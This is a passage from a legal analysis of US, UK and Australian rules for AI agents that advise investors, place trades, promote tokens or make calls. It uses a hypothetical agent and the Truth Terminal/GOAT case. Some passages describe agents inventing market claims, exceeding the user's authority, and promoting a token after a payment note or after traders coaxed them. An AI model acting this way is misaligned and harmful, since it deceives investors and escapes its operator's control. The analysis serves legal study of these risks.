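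The company that trained the model is probably not an adviser here, because it sells text generation to Mara, who sells the advice to the subscriber. This is less clear when the company itself offers a chatbot to the public, because it then deals directly with the person asking about her savings.

The Advisers Act imposes strict duties on advisers but gives investors limited remedies. In Transamerica v. Lewis (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid, but can't sue for damages under it. A subscriber who lost $40,000 on the agent's advice might get her $8 a month back this way, but she would need another claim, such as negligence under state law or securities fraud, to recover the $40,000.

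### An agent that places the trades

The third service could also fall under a second registration rule, the one for brokers. A broker is anyone "engaged in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others", and brokers must generally register with the SEC. Debevoise warns that the developer or operator of a tool designed to place trades for other people could count as a broker, depending on what the tool does. Courts also tend to consider whether the business earns a commission on each trade or handles customers' money. Mara's flat monthly fee would help her on the question of commissions.

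Having the agent place orders wouldn't help Mara avoid being an adviser. If the agent also chooses what to buy, she is managing the subscriber's money, and the subscriber may learn of a decision only after losing money on it. A business that makes such decisions for paying clients is clearly an adviser.

A free speech defence would also be weaker here than for the morning note. In CFTC v. Vartuli (2000), a federal appeals court considered software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures. The seller had told customers to follow the signals without using their own judgment. The court held that signals used this way were not protected speech, and that the seller could be required to register under the separate law on commodity trading. An agent that executes its own signals leaves even less room for the customer's judgment.

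Suppose the subscriber cancels Mara's app and connects a general-purpose agent to her own brokerage account. She is now the operator, but she doesn't have to register because she is trading her own money. It also becomes much harder to say who else should register.

### When the customer brings the agent

Miczulski reports in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* that the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers hand their accounts to an AI agent less than a month before 23 June 2026.

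If Robinhood or another broker recommended shares through its own AI agent, the existing rules would fit reasonably well. Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020, requires brokers to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend a security. The broker has to understand the investment, consider the customer's circumstances and address its own conflicts of interest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises US brokers, requires each firm to have a system for supervising its business. Brokers must also keep records of their orders and communications.

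All these duties apply to what the broker does, including recommending shares through software. FINRA told its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The law firm Debevoise says there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. Complying may be difficult, because the broker has to show why the agent picked one security over the reasonably available alternatives, and for many models there is no reliable way to identify what led to an answer.

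When a customer uses an outside agent, the rules no longer match what the broker does. Regulation Best Interest applies only if the broker recommends something, but here the customer's agent picks the stock and the broker just receives an order. The broker's supervisors have no authority over the agent. The broker can record the order, but the prompts and reasoning behind it may exist only in the developer's logs or on the customer's computer.

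A letter from seven House Democrats, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), describes disclosures in which brokerage platforms deny that they control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. Denying that they recommend the agents probably helps brokers most, because it is meant to keep Regulation Best Interest from applying.

A disclaimer alone shouldn't decide whether a message counts as investment advice. Regulators ask whether a customer could reasonably take the message as a call to buy or sell, so a broker that displayed an outside agent's stock picks on its own home screen might be recommending them. Even when it recommends nothing, a broker has to seek good prices for customers' orders, protect their accounts and watch for market manipulation, whether a person or an AI agent chose the trade.

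SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the blog elmerdata.ai, objects that this principle covers only the easy case, where the broker supplies the agent. When the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects them, it isn't obvious who deployed the tool.

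The objection is right, and the word "deploy" is only part of the problem. In Mara's original case, the operator and the victim were different people, so making the operator responsible helped the victim. A customer who connects an outside agent is both the operator and the likely victim, so a rule that operators answer for their agents would leave her to bear her own losses.

### What US regulators have said

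Officials have discussed these problems but not resolved them. On 3 February 2026, Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, spoke to an investment-fund trade group. According to MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI*, he imagined an ordinary investor asking questions of an AI agent, supplied by a fund or its adviser, instead of reading "a 200-page document". The fund would train the agent on its offering documents, and the agent would give plain-English answers about fees, strategies and conflicts.

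Among other legal questions, Daly asked whether it would "require registration as an investment adviser" and how anyone would supervise it. Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026) notes that he called such questions "solvable" but previewed no new rules. He invited firms to come forward with proposals and, according to Simpson Thacher's *Daly Discusses the Future of E-Delivery* (2026), encouraged them to request no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they won't recommend enforcement against a described plan.

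Lowe suggests a partial answer to Daly's registration question. An agent that explains a fund's exit fee is passing on information from the offering documents, but if it tells a retired customer that the fund would suit her, it is giving personal advice, and someone would have to be responsible for that advice as an adviser. But customers will ask for both information and advice in the same conversation.

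A month earlier, Daly had been more cautious about models that can carry out their own recommendations, saying they shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He was speaking about how advisers vote their clients' shares, but the concern applies at least as strongly to trading.

FINRA published its observations on AI agents on 27 January 2026 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). The post, Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes agents that brokers were beginning to explore, including conversational agents that answer questions and carry out tasks, and trade execution agents that devise strategies and place orders. The risks Ruppert lists include agents that exceed the user's intended authority, reasoning that is hard to trace, and general-purpose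 agents that lack knowledge of the industry.

Under its closing disclaimer, the post creates no new requirements or interpretations and doesn't relieve firms of any existing obligation. A broker therefore can't cite the post as permission to use a trade execution agent, and a customer can't sue a broker just for ignoring one of the listed risks. The post might still serve as evidence that brokers knew about those risks by early 2026.

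In their letter of 23 June, House Democrats asked Atkins 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. They asked what obligations and liability developers bear when their agents trade for ordinary investors (question 4) and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent (question 6). They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or adviser (question 7), and whether agents, or the people who provide or control them, must act in the user's best interest or take on fiduciary duties (question 8).

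Another question in the letter is whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents will trade on invented information, social media rumours or planted instructions. If Mara's promotional agent posted an invented claim about a listed company, other people's agents could trade on it within minutes, before any human had read it.

The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a July 2023 plan. It would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, according to a summary on JD Supra. The SEC withdrew the plan in June 2025. Reviving it would do little about outside agents, because it covered technology that brokers and advisers use themselves.

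The SEC had published no reply by 13 August, according to elmerdata.ai, and none appears to have followed since. The blog's explanation is that the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena, and that agencies often answer such letters late, privately or never. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and can compel testimony.

Later statements from the SEC and FINRA concern firms that are already registered. The SEC's 2027 examination priorities, published in October, include new reviews of how brokers follow Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). FINRA published its annual oversight report on 7 December. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts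 AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

FINRA's suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading or payment systems. But brokers now let customers connect agents that trade. A firm could keep its own closely supervised agent away from trading, as FINRA suggests, while its customers' agents trade every day without any supervision from the firm.

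### Britain's line between general and dedicated tools

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a clearer position than the SEC. It doesn't regulate general-purpose AI tools, which respond to many kinds of prompts and aren't set up to help with financial decisions, but it would probably regulate a tool deployed specifically to give financial advice. Mara's portfolio service would probably need authorisation in Britain, while a general chatbot that gave the same subscriber the same answer would not.

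In a review commissioned by the FCA and published on 6 July 2026, Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's executive directors, wrote that personal recommendations from a chatbot could blur the boundary of regulated advice, and that recommendations that continually adapt to the user may start to look like such advice. Seers reports in *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* that Mills urged the FCA to consider within three to six months whether to "secure and adapt" the limits of its remit. The six-month deadline would fall in January 2027, but the FCA doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

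The FCA then surveyed 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. It ran the survey on 24 July and released the results in August. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Of those surveyed, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought Britain's official schemes would compensate them if AI advice went wrong. The survey also found that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output.

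These figures describe younger people interested in investing, not the British public, and come from a fairly small online survey of 666 people. Of the respondents, 73% knew that AI can get things wrong. The respondents' mistake was to assume that a compensation scheme would cover them if it did. A warning that a chatbot "may make mistakes" doesn't correct that assumption, because someone can expect errors and still believe they are covered.

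### Australia's test of apparent intention

Under Australian law, a recommendation or opinion counts as financial product advice if its provider intends it to influence a decision about a financial product, or if someone could reasonably regard it as having that purpose. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Some Stories Of Genies, Fable And Funk* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that a company might argue its model intends nothing. That argument is much less useful against the second test, which is objective, because a sentence such as "you should move your savings into this fund" looks intended to influence, whatever produced it.

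Advice becomes personal, and subject to stricter duties, if the provider has considered at least one of the customer's objectives, financial situation or needs, or if a reasonable customer might expect the provider to have done so. The High Court confirmed in a 2021 case against the bank Westpac that one of the three is enough. Westpac's staff had phoned customers, asked why they might want to combine their pension accounts, and encouraged them to move money to Westpac. The court held that the calls were personal advice, although the bank had treated them as general advice.

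An agent that makes similar calls, or remembers what a customer said last month, would have trouble keeping its advice general. Personal advice must serve the customer's best interests, and the firm doubts that many models will ask the questions needed to identify them. It thinks a clear disclaimer can affect what a customer reasonably expects, as long as the model doesn't contradict it by using personal details. But a thorough enough disclaimer might warn customers not to rely on the tool for what it was built to do.

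The analysis describes an irony like the one in Britain. A licensed firm's model is subject to all these rules, but someone can get much the same output from a general AI model that isn't.

### Are general chatbots already giving regulated advice?

Some critics think the regulators have misread their own law. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose AI "deserves serious scrutiny", and describes testing widely available models by asking them for financial advice.

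Critics have a fairly strong legal case that a general-purpose chatbot can give regulated investment advice. UK law regulates advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment if someone gives it by way of business. If a user describes her savings and a chatbot tells her to sell one named fund and buy another, the answer has the same content as an adviser's, and she can lose the same money by following it. This is true whether or not the chatbot also does unrelated tasks.

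The argument also applies in the United States. A chatbot subscription is compensation, and the SEC staff's 1987 guidance treats people as advisers if they recommend specific securities more than rarely. A popular chatbot may do so thousands of times a day. The publisher exclusion fits poorly because each answer goes to one person and responds to their circumstances.

Defenders of the current line can reply that a developer is in the business of supplying a general tool, and that the user turns it towards investments. A library doesn't become an adviser by lending books on shares. Treating every general chatbot as an adviser would also force its developer to assess the finances of anyone who asked about a stock, or else block such questions. People who can't afford an adviser would lose an often useful source of explanations.

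The reply works well for explanations and general comparisons, which the law mostly doesn't regulate, but less well for an answer that tells a particular person to sell a particular fund. A library doesn't read a visitor's bank statements and tell her what to do. Developers can also separate the two kinds of answer, at least roughly, by letting a model explain how bond funds work while training it not to choose one for the user. This filter is imperfect, but it would preserve most of what the defenders want to protect.

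The FCA's distinction will also become harder to apply as products change. A developer that invites users to link their brokerage accounts, stores their holdings and offers to place orders can hardly argue that it never set the tool up for financial decisions, even if the tool has other uses.

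## Who is liable when an agent promotes a stock or a crypto token?

The operator of an agent that praises the same stock to everyone probably falls outside the adviser rules, but is still subject to the rules on paid promotion. Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans touting, which means promoting a security for pay from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the payment.

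### The rule against hidden payments

The statute, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, applies to "any person" who is paid to publish, publicise or circulate a communication describing a security, even if the communication doesn't offer the security for sale. The payment must come "directly or indirectly" from the issuer that created the security, an underwriter that helps distribute it, or a dealer that trades in it. A promise of later payment counts. The promoter must disclose both the payment and its amount.

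Section 17(b) doesn't mention falsity or intent. Courts generally let the SEC enforce it without proving scienter, the recklessness or intent to deceive that most securities-fraud claims require.

Kim Kardashian's settlement shows how little the SEC has to allege. On 13 June 2021 she posted about EMAX, a crypto token sold by EthereumMax, to roughly 225 million Instagram followers (Baker McKenzie, *Kim Kardashian's Crypto Post Costs Her $1.26 Million*, 2022). She attributed the recommendation to her "friends" and put an "#AD" tag at the bottom. The tag did not satisfy the SEC, which requires promoters to disclose how much they were paid (Fortune, 2022).

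The SEC (2022) found that EthereumMax had paid Kim Kardashian $250,000 to promote its EMAX token. She settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years. She gave up about $260,000, her fee plus interest, and paid a $1 million penalty. Because she settled, no court had to decide whether EMAX was a security.

### Tokens sent to an agent's wallet

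Suppose Mara's agent has a crypto wallet. One night the issuer of a new token sends the agent two million tokens with a note asking for a mention. The agent reads the note and praises the token to Mara's followers. Mara finds out the next morning. Assume for now that the token is a security.

Mara is the most likely publisher, because she set up the account to promote things and can delete its posts. The developer's model wrote the praise, but neither the developer nor the social network received anything from the issuer.

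Software can't own property, so the tokens presumably belong to Mara if she controls the wallet. The words "directly or indirectly" also make it hard for her to argue that the issuer paid a program rather than her.

She has a better argument about whether the praise was "for" the payment. On most public blockchains anyone can send tokens to any address, and a person who receives an unrequested gift hasn't agreed to anything. But the agent read the note and then did what the sender asked. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can form a contract without its user's knowledge, so the lack of a human bargain may not protect her. The agent's logs would matter a great deal, because if the transfer never entered the model's context, the agent can hardly have posted in exchange for it.

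The duty to disclose would then fall on someone who didn't know there was anything to disclose. The SEC could probably still bring a civil case, although a court might be reluctant to impose a large penalty. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation, which would be very hard to prove. An operator could avoid the problem by blocking the agent from posting about any token in its wallet. Leaving readers to look up the wallet on a public ledger wouldn't be enough, since the ledger doesn't show why the tokens are there.

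If Mara had bought the tokens on the open market, Section 17(b) would not apply, because no issuer would have paid her. She could still commit fraud by urging others to buy while hiding a plan to sell.

### What happened with Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher from New Zealand, trained a version of the open model Llama on strange conversations between chatbots and connected it to an X account called Truth Terminal, which began posting in June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The Daily Dot noted that it wasn't clear how the bot interacted with the wallet, "if at all".

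*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction posted on an online forum, reports that the bot posted about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus", at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October. An hour later, an X user linked it to a newly created token, GOAT. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token, and 12 minutes later it replied that it did. Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* quotes the bot calling GOAT "a funny meme that has people excited", and reports that traders who already held the token had coaxed the bot into discussing it.

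GOAT launched with a market value of about $4,000. By 22 October, it had reached $300 million, according to Horowitz and Andreessen's *Truth Terminal* (2024), which attributes the token to an anonymous developer. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* also reports that neither Ayrey nor the bot created it.

Ayrey later disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000, and had not traded any of it. He also said he controlled the bot's wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. Other people kept sending the bot new tokens in the hope that it would promote them, according to a report quoted by amistrongeryet in *So this went viral yesterday*.

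Accounts of the bot's independence vary. Ayrey said it "writes all of its own tweets" and that he didn't put messages into its prompts. But in CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among "branches" of its output, and Protos reports that the bot often relied on human discretion. These accounts are compatible, since a person can choose which drafts to pursue without writing any of them.

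No regulator appears to have acted against Ayrey over the posts.

### Did anyone break the touting rule?

If GOAT were a security, the SEC would have a stronger argument that Ayrey was the publisher than that Mara was. Ayrey was awake, asked the question that led to the endorsement, and personally controlled the bot. Protos argues that any duties to disclose were his, and that seems right.

A touting claim would be weakest on payment, because none of these accounts shows that GOAT's developer paid for the endorsement of 11 October. Tokens from ordinary traders wouldn't count as payment unless the traders were acting as underwriters or dealers. Ayrey's holding might interest readers of the bot's posts, but owning a token isn't the same as being paid by its issuer. The case for touting is stronger for the new tokens that people sent later, if the tokens' creators sent them and the bot promoted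 them in return.

Even with proof of payment, the SEC would have needed to show that the tokens were securities.

### Is the token a security?

To decide whether an unusual asset such as a token is a security, US courts use a test from SEC v. W.J. Howey Co., a 1946 Supreme Court case. The asset qualifies if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Courts don't need this test for company shares, which are securities anyway.

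On 27 February 2025, SEC staff took the view that typical meme coins fail the Howey test. A meme coin is a token based on an internet joke or trend, whose promoter tries to attract an enthusiastic crowd of buyers. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* compares meme coins to collectibles. Promoters don't pool buyers' money to build anything, and the price depends on speculation and market sentiment. Promoters who mostly hype a coin and get it listed for trading are unlikely to be making the kind of effort Howey requires.

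The staff concluded that the securities laws don't protect people who buy these coins, and GOAT looks like a typical example. An agent can therefore post about such a coin repeatedly without turning it into a security, as long as the posts only generate excitement.

Mara's position would be worse if the token were her own and the agent invented a plan for it. If the agent announced that she would spend the proceeds on new features that would raise the token's price, buyers would expect to profit from her work. A joke token could then become part of an investment contract, which is a security, and Mara might have needed to register the sale. She could say she never authorised the promise, but buyers would reasonably rely on what the token's official account told them.

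The staff statement has no legal force, and it doesn't cover products labelled "meme coins" only to avoid regulation. The Commission went further in the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which took effect on 23 March 2026. It classifies meme coins as "digital collectibles", as Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* explains. Digital collectibles are generally not securities, although fractional interests in them can be, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's New Framework for Crypto Assets Under Howey*.

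The Commission promised to enforce the law consistently with this interpretation, so an SEC case over a paid post about an ordinary meme coin is now unlikely. It also acknowledged that Howey still binds it, so courts could still disagree about a particular token. Congress could settle the matter, but the Clarity Act, which would have created a regulatory framework for crypto, suffered a defeat in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (Nam, 2026, *This bill could reshape crypto in America*).

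### What covers a token that isn't a security?

When the staff statement came out, Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that who would oversee meme coins was an open question. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is part of the answer, since it joined the 2026 interpretation and said that some tokens outside the securities laws could be commodities.

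The CFTC's Rule 180.1 bans fraud and manipulation in ordinary commodity trading, though the agency doesn't supervise that trading the way the SEC supervises the stock market. In 2021 the CFTC sued the software entrepreneur John McAfee, alleging that he and an associate secretly bought tokens, promoted them on Twitter and sold as the price rose. An operator who used an agent for the same scheme would face the same accusation. But the CFTC has to prove intent or recklessness, and its rules have no direct counterpart to Section 17(b), so a truthful post that someone secretly paid for may not violate them.

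Consumer law fits that post better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive commercial practices without proving intent to deceive. Its endorsement guides tell advertisers and endorsers to disclose a connection, such as a payment, that readers wouldn't expect and that would affect how they judge the endorsement. The FTC revised the guides in 2023 so that an endorser can be something that only appears to be a person, such as a computer-generated influencer. Mara therefore couldn't avoid the guides by arguing that her agent has no opinions.

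The FTC's endorsement guides usually don't require endorsers to disclose how much they were paid, so a prominent version of Kardashian's "#AD" might have satisfied them. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, but consumer laws in many states let them sue over similar conduct.

### Who made the statement?

Fraud requires more than a hidden payment. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans deception in connection with buying or selling a security, and both the SEC and investors can sue under it. If Mara's agent invents a takeover of a listed company, and readers buy the shares before the truth comes out, those readers would probably start with a claim under this rule.

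One part of the rule covers anyone who "makes" an untrue statement of material fact. In Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders (2011), an investment adviser helped prepare a fund's allegedly misleading prospectuses. The Supreme Court held that only the fund made the statements, because the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over what a statement says and whether to communicate it. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker decides whether to deliver them.

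The developer of Mara's model looks like the speechwriter. Mara could object that she wasn't the maker either, because she didn't decide what the post said or whether to publish it. But Janus concerns authority, and she kept the authority to review, stop and delete posts even though she didn't use it. Otherwise an operator could arrange for a statement to have no maker by leaving the agent unsupervised.

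Law professor Seth Oranburg argues in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform might be the maker of an investment advertisement when its generative AI has ultimate authority over the finished ad. He acknowledges that no court has addressed this argument. The argument is promising where software writes several versions of an ad and publishes the most effective one without showing it to the advertiser. If the advertiser sees the ad and chooses to run it, the platform is like a speechwriter, who drafts a statement but is not its maker.

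A person can also be liable for spreading someone else's false statement. In Lorenzo v. SEC (2019), an investment banker emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew its assets were worth far less. His boss had supplied the content, so he wasn't the statement's maker. The Supreme Court still held him liable under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that ban fraudulent schemes and practices. An operator who reads the agent's invented takeover story, realises it is false and shares it from a personal account would risk the same liability.

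### Intent when nobody chose the words

For a claim under Rule 10b-5, courts generally accept recklessness in place of intent, but they mean something much worse than carelessness. The defendant must have known about the danger of misleading investors, or the danger must have been so obvious that the defendant must have known about it.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes this harder for investors. Their complaint must raise a "strong inference" of scienter before they can demand the defendant's documents, and that inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Mara has a good innocent explanation, which is that nobody had read the post. Investors would need further evidence, such as proof that she had seen earlier invented stories and ignored them.

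The operator's instructions may matter more than the post. If Mara buys shares and tells her agent to do whatever it takes to raise the price, she has set a deceptive scheme in motion, or at least ignored an obvious risk of one, even if she doesn't know which lie the agent will tell. Lorenzo suggests that the scheme provisions could apply to her. An instruction to "write about interesting companies" wouldn't support the inference that she had done either.

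Operators can also deceive investors about the agent itself. The Defiant reported that the GOAT token fell by nearly 60% after Truth Terminal misspelled a word on 20 October 2024 and some traders concluded that a human was writing its posts. No public evidence shows that they were right, but the fall suggests that buyers cared whether the account was independent. An operator who falsely claimed that an agent wrote its own posts could therefore be misstating a material fact.

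The SEC has an easier option than private investors. Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act bans obtaining money or property through an untrue statement when offering or selling a security, and the Supreme Court held in Aaron v. SEC (1980) that this provision doesn't require scienter. If Mara was selling a token that counts as a security, and her agent invented facts about it, the SEC could argue that she was negligent to let the agent post unsupervised. Most courts don't let investors sue under this provision.

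### Why investors lost against Meta

Investors usually prefer state-law claims such as negligence, which don't require proof of scienter. Investors who sued Meta over stock scams brought such claims. In March 2026 they overcame Meta's Section 230 defense because its AI had allegedly written parts of the ads, but in June they lost on the same theory.

The investors in Bouck v. Meta bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026), the scammers in the WhatsApp groups predicted returns of up to 380% within 30 days and offered to cover most losses. The shares rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents. The investors alleged losses of more than $300 million.

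Meta relied on the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). After the 1995 reforms, investors had begun bringing securities class actions under state law to avoid the stricter requirements. SLUSA prevents this by barring large state-law class actions that allege a misrepresentation in connection with buying or selling a "covered security", which mainly means a security listed on a national exchange.

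The investors replied that the ads never named China Liberal and only persuaded them to join the groups. Judge Richard Seeborg accused them of "trying to have it both ways" and dismissed the suit on 11 June. The investors had said they would not have joined without the celebrity endorsements, and they were injured only because they then bought the shares. Seeborg reasoned that SLUSA applied if the ads mattered to those purchases, and that otherwise the investors had no case against Meta.

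On 17 July, Judge William Orrick followed him in Daigneau v. Meta and Irving v. Meta, which concerned similar schemes involving Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics. WilmerHale (2026), which defended Meta, counts the rulings as three consecutive victories. Investors in the two later cases have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

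Seeborg left the Bouck investors free to sue again under federal securities law. They would have to show that Meta made the statements or took part in a scheme, and that it acted with scienter. Merely helping the scammers wouldn't be enough, because the Supreme Court held in 1994 that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 for aiding a fraud. Goldman thinks it would be "difficult or impossible" to hold Meta liable this way. Meta could also raise Section 230 again, since that law has no exception for private securities claims.

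Investors can instead sue in smaller numbers. SLUSA covers a lawsuit seeking damages for more than 50 people, or one in which named plaintiffs sue on behalf of others. Someone who lost $200,000 could bring an individual negligence claim, but someone who lost $2,000 would spend more on lawyers than the claim is worth. The SEC can also pursue people who knowingly or recklessly aid a fraud, and SLUSA preserves state regulators' power to bring their own cases.

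A meme coin isn't a covered security, so SLUSA doesn't stop its buyers from bringing a class action under state law. Although federal securities law doesn't protect people who bought GOAT, they could use this procedure, which is closed to people who bought shares on Nasdaq.

### Britain's rule on financial promotions

British law depends less on how a token is classified or what the promoter intended. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bans anyone acting in the course of business from communicating an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, unless an authorised firm communicates it or approves its content. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

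Since October 2023 the rule has covered most transferable crypto tokens, with special provisions for registered crypto firms, so it would probably apply to a token like GOAT, which the SEC leaves alone. The Financial Conduct Authority has warned that even a meme can be a financial promotion. Publishing a promotion without prior approval breaches the rule even if the promoter discloses being paid.

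Under the Act, "communicate" includes causing a communication to be made. This covers an operator like Mara, who caused the post by setting her agent to work, even if she didn't choose the words. She has a defence if she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, but that would be hard to prove if she let the agent discuss investments without review. She could argue more plausibly that a free hobby project isn't a business, though that argument would be weaker once somebody had sent it tokens.

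The rule applies even when someone runs the agent from abroad, as long as the post can have an effect in the UK. A social network can use an exemption for mere conduits only if somebody else devised the whole communication and the network didn't select or modify its content. The network would probably lose that exemption if its own AI tool had written part of the promotion.

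## Which rules apply when an agent calls, emails or messages people for business or donations?

Several US solicitation rules apply regardless of what the operator knew, so it often won't help Mara that nobody read a message before it went out.

Suppose Mara gives her agent an email account and a phone line with a synthetic voice, and tells it to find customers and donors. The law is much stricter about the calls than the emails.

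### Calls with an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), found in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, bans calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has expressly agreed beforehand or the call is for an emergency. The text also exempts calls to collect debts owed to the US government, but the Supreme Court struck down that exemption in 2020. A similar ban covers home landlines, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can exempt some of those calls.

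The ban on artificial-voice calls to mobile phones applies whatever the call is about. *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports a suit over calls to a man who didn't want to sell the dealer his car. An offer to buy a car arguably isn't a "telephone solicitation", which the statute defines as a call that encourages someone to buy, rent or invest in something. That could defeat a claim under the separate Do Not Call rules, but the artificial-voice ban has no such limit. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a similar class action against three law firms that allegedly used AI-generated calls to find clients.

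The statute doesn't define "artificial", and in 1991 no software could hold a phone conversation. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), an FCC ruling released on 8 February, confirmed that the ban covers AI-generated voices. The FCC refused to exempt technology that supposedly works like a live operator, so Mara couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that her agent listens and answers as a person would. FCC rules require the message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. A sales call must also offer a way to opt out, and the recipient must have consented in writing.

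The ban doesn't cover an agent that only answers customers' calls, because Mara didn't make those calls. Courts have also read the ban as covering how a call begins. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim in Howard v. Republican National Committee over a video that the recipient had to choose to play. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) explains that the court contrasted the video with a voicemail consisting of a recorded robocall, and held that the ban doesn't reach a call merely accompanied by an artificial voice. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* reports a similar result where a live operator made the call and a recording played partway through.

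Based on these rulings, a business might argue that it can have a person say hello and then hand the call to an AI agent, even though the recipient never agreed to talk to a machine. The FCC is likely to be unsympathetic, since in 2020 it refused to exempt calls on which a live worker chose which recorded clips to play.

### Why courts can disagree with the FCC

Many federal trial courts used to treat FCC rulings as binding. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025). McKesson, a healthcare company, had sent unsolicited fax advertisements. While the lawsuit was pending, the FCC ruled that online fax services fell outside the TCPA. The trial court considered itself bound by that ruling, which left the plaintiff with a claim for only 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages.

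The Supreme Court ruled six to three that trial courts must interpret the TCPA for themselves, while giving the FCC's view "appropriate respect". McKesson had argued that the only way to contest an FCC order was in an appeals court within 60 days. But the law that created the 60-day procedure didn't forbid later challenges, and the majority thought it unfair to expect everyone an order might affect to challenge it straight away.

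A company sued over AI calls can therefore argue that the FCC misread the statute. It might say that Congress was worried about recordings, which can't answer questions, and that an AI agent is more like a human caller. This argument looks weak because the statute bans prerecorded voices separately, so "artificial" must cover something else, and a software-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The Ninth Circuit also described artificial voices as including AI-generated ones in Trim v. Reward Zone, a 2023 case about text messages.

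McLaughlin seems more likely to change other parts of telemarketing law. In early 2026 a federal court in Maryland rejected the FCC's requirement that consent to telemarketing calls be in writing. Courts also disagree about whether texts count as calls under the Do Not Call rules, which let people sue over repeated "telephone calls". People who receive texts from an agent may have to rely on those rules, because the artificial-voice ban doesn't cover written messages. JD Supra reports that a Texas federal court counted texts as calls in January 2026. Three weeks later a Georgia court took the opposite view, and Hogan Lovells describes it as one of a growing number to do so. The question has since reached the appeals courts.

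The FCC can also loosen its own rules. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked it to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial voices without consent. According to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026), the group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Consumer advocates feared a surge of misleading calls. A waiver for political organisations wouldn't help Mara sell an app.

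### What 10,000 calls could cost

Under the TCPA, a recipient can claim $500 for each unlawful call, or their actual loss if that is higher. If Mara's agent called 10,000 people once each without consent, she could owe $5 million. If she broke the law wilfully or knowingly, a court can choose to triple the award, so the total could reach $15 million.

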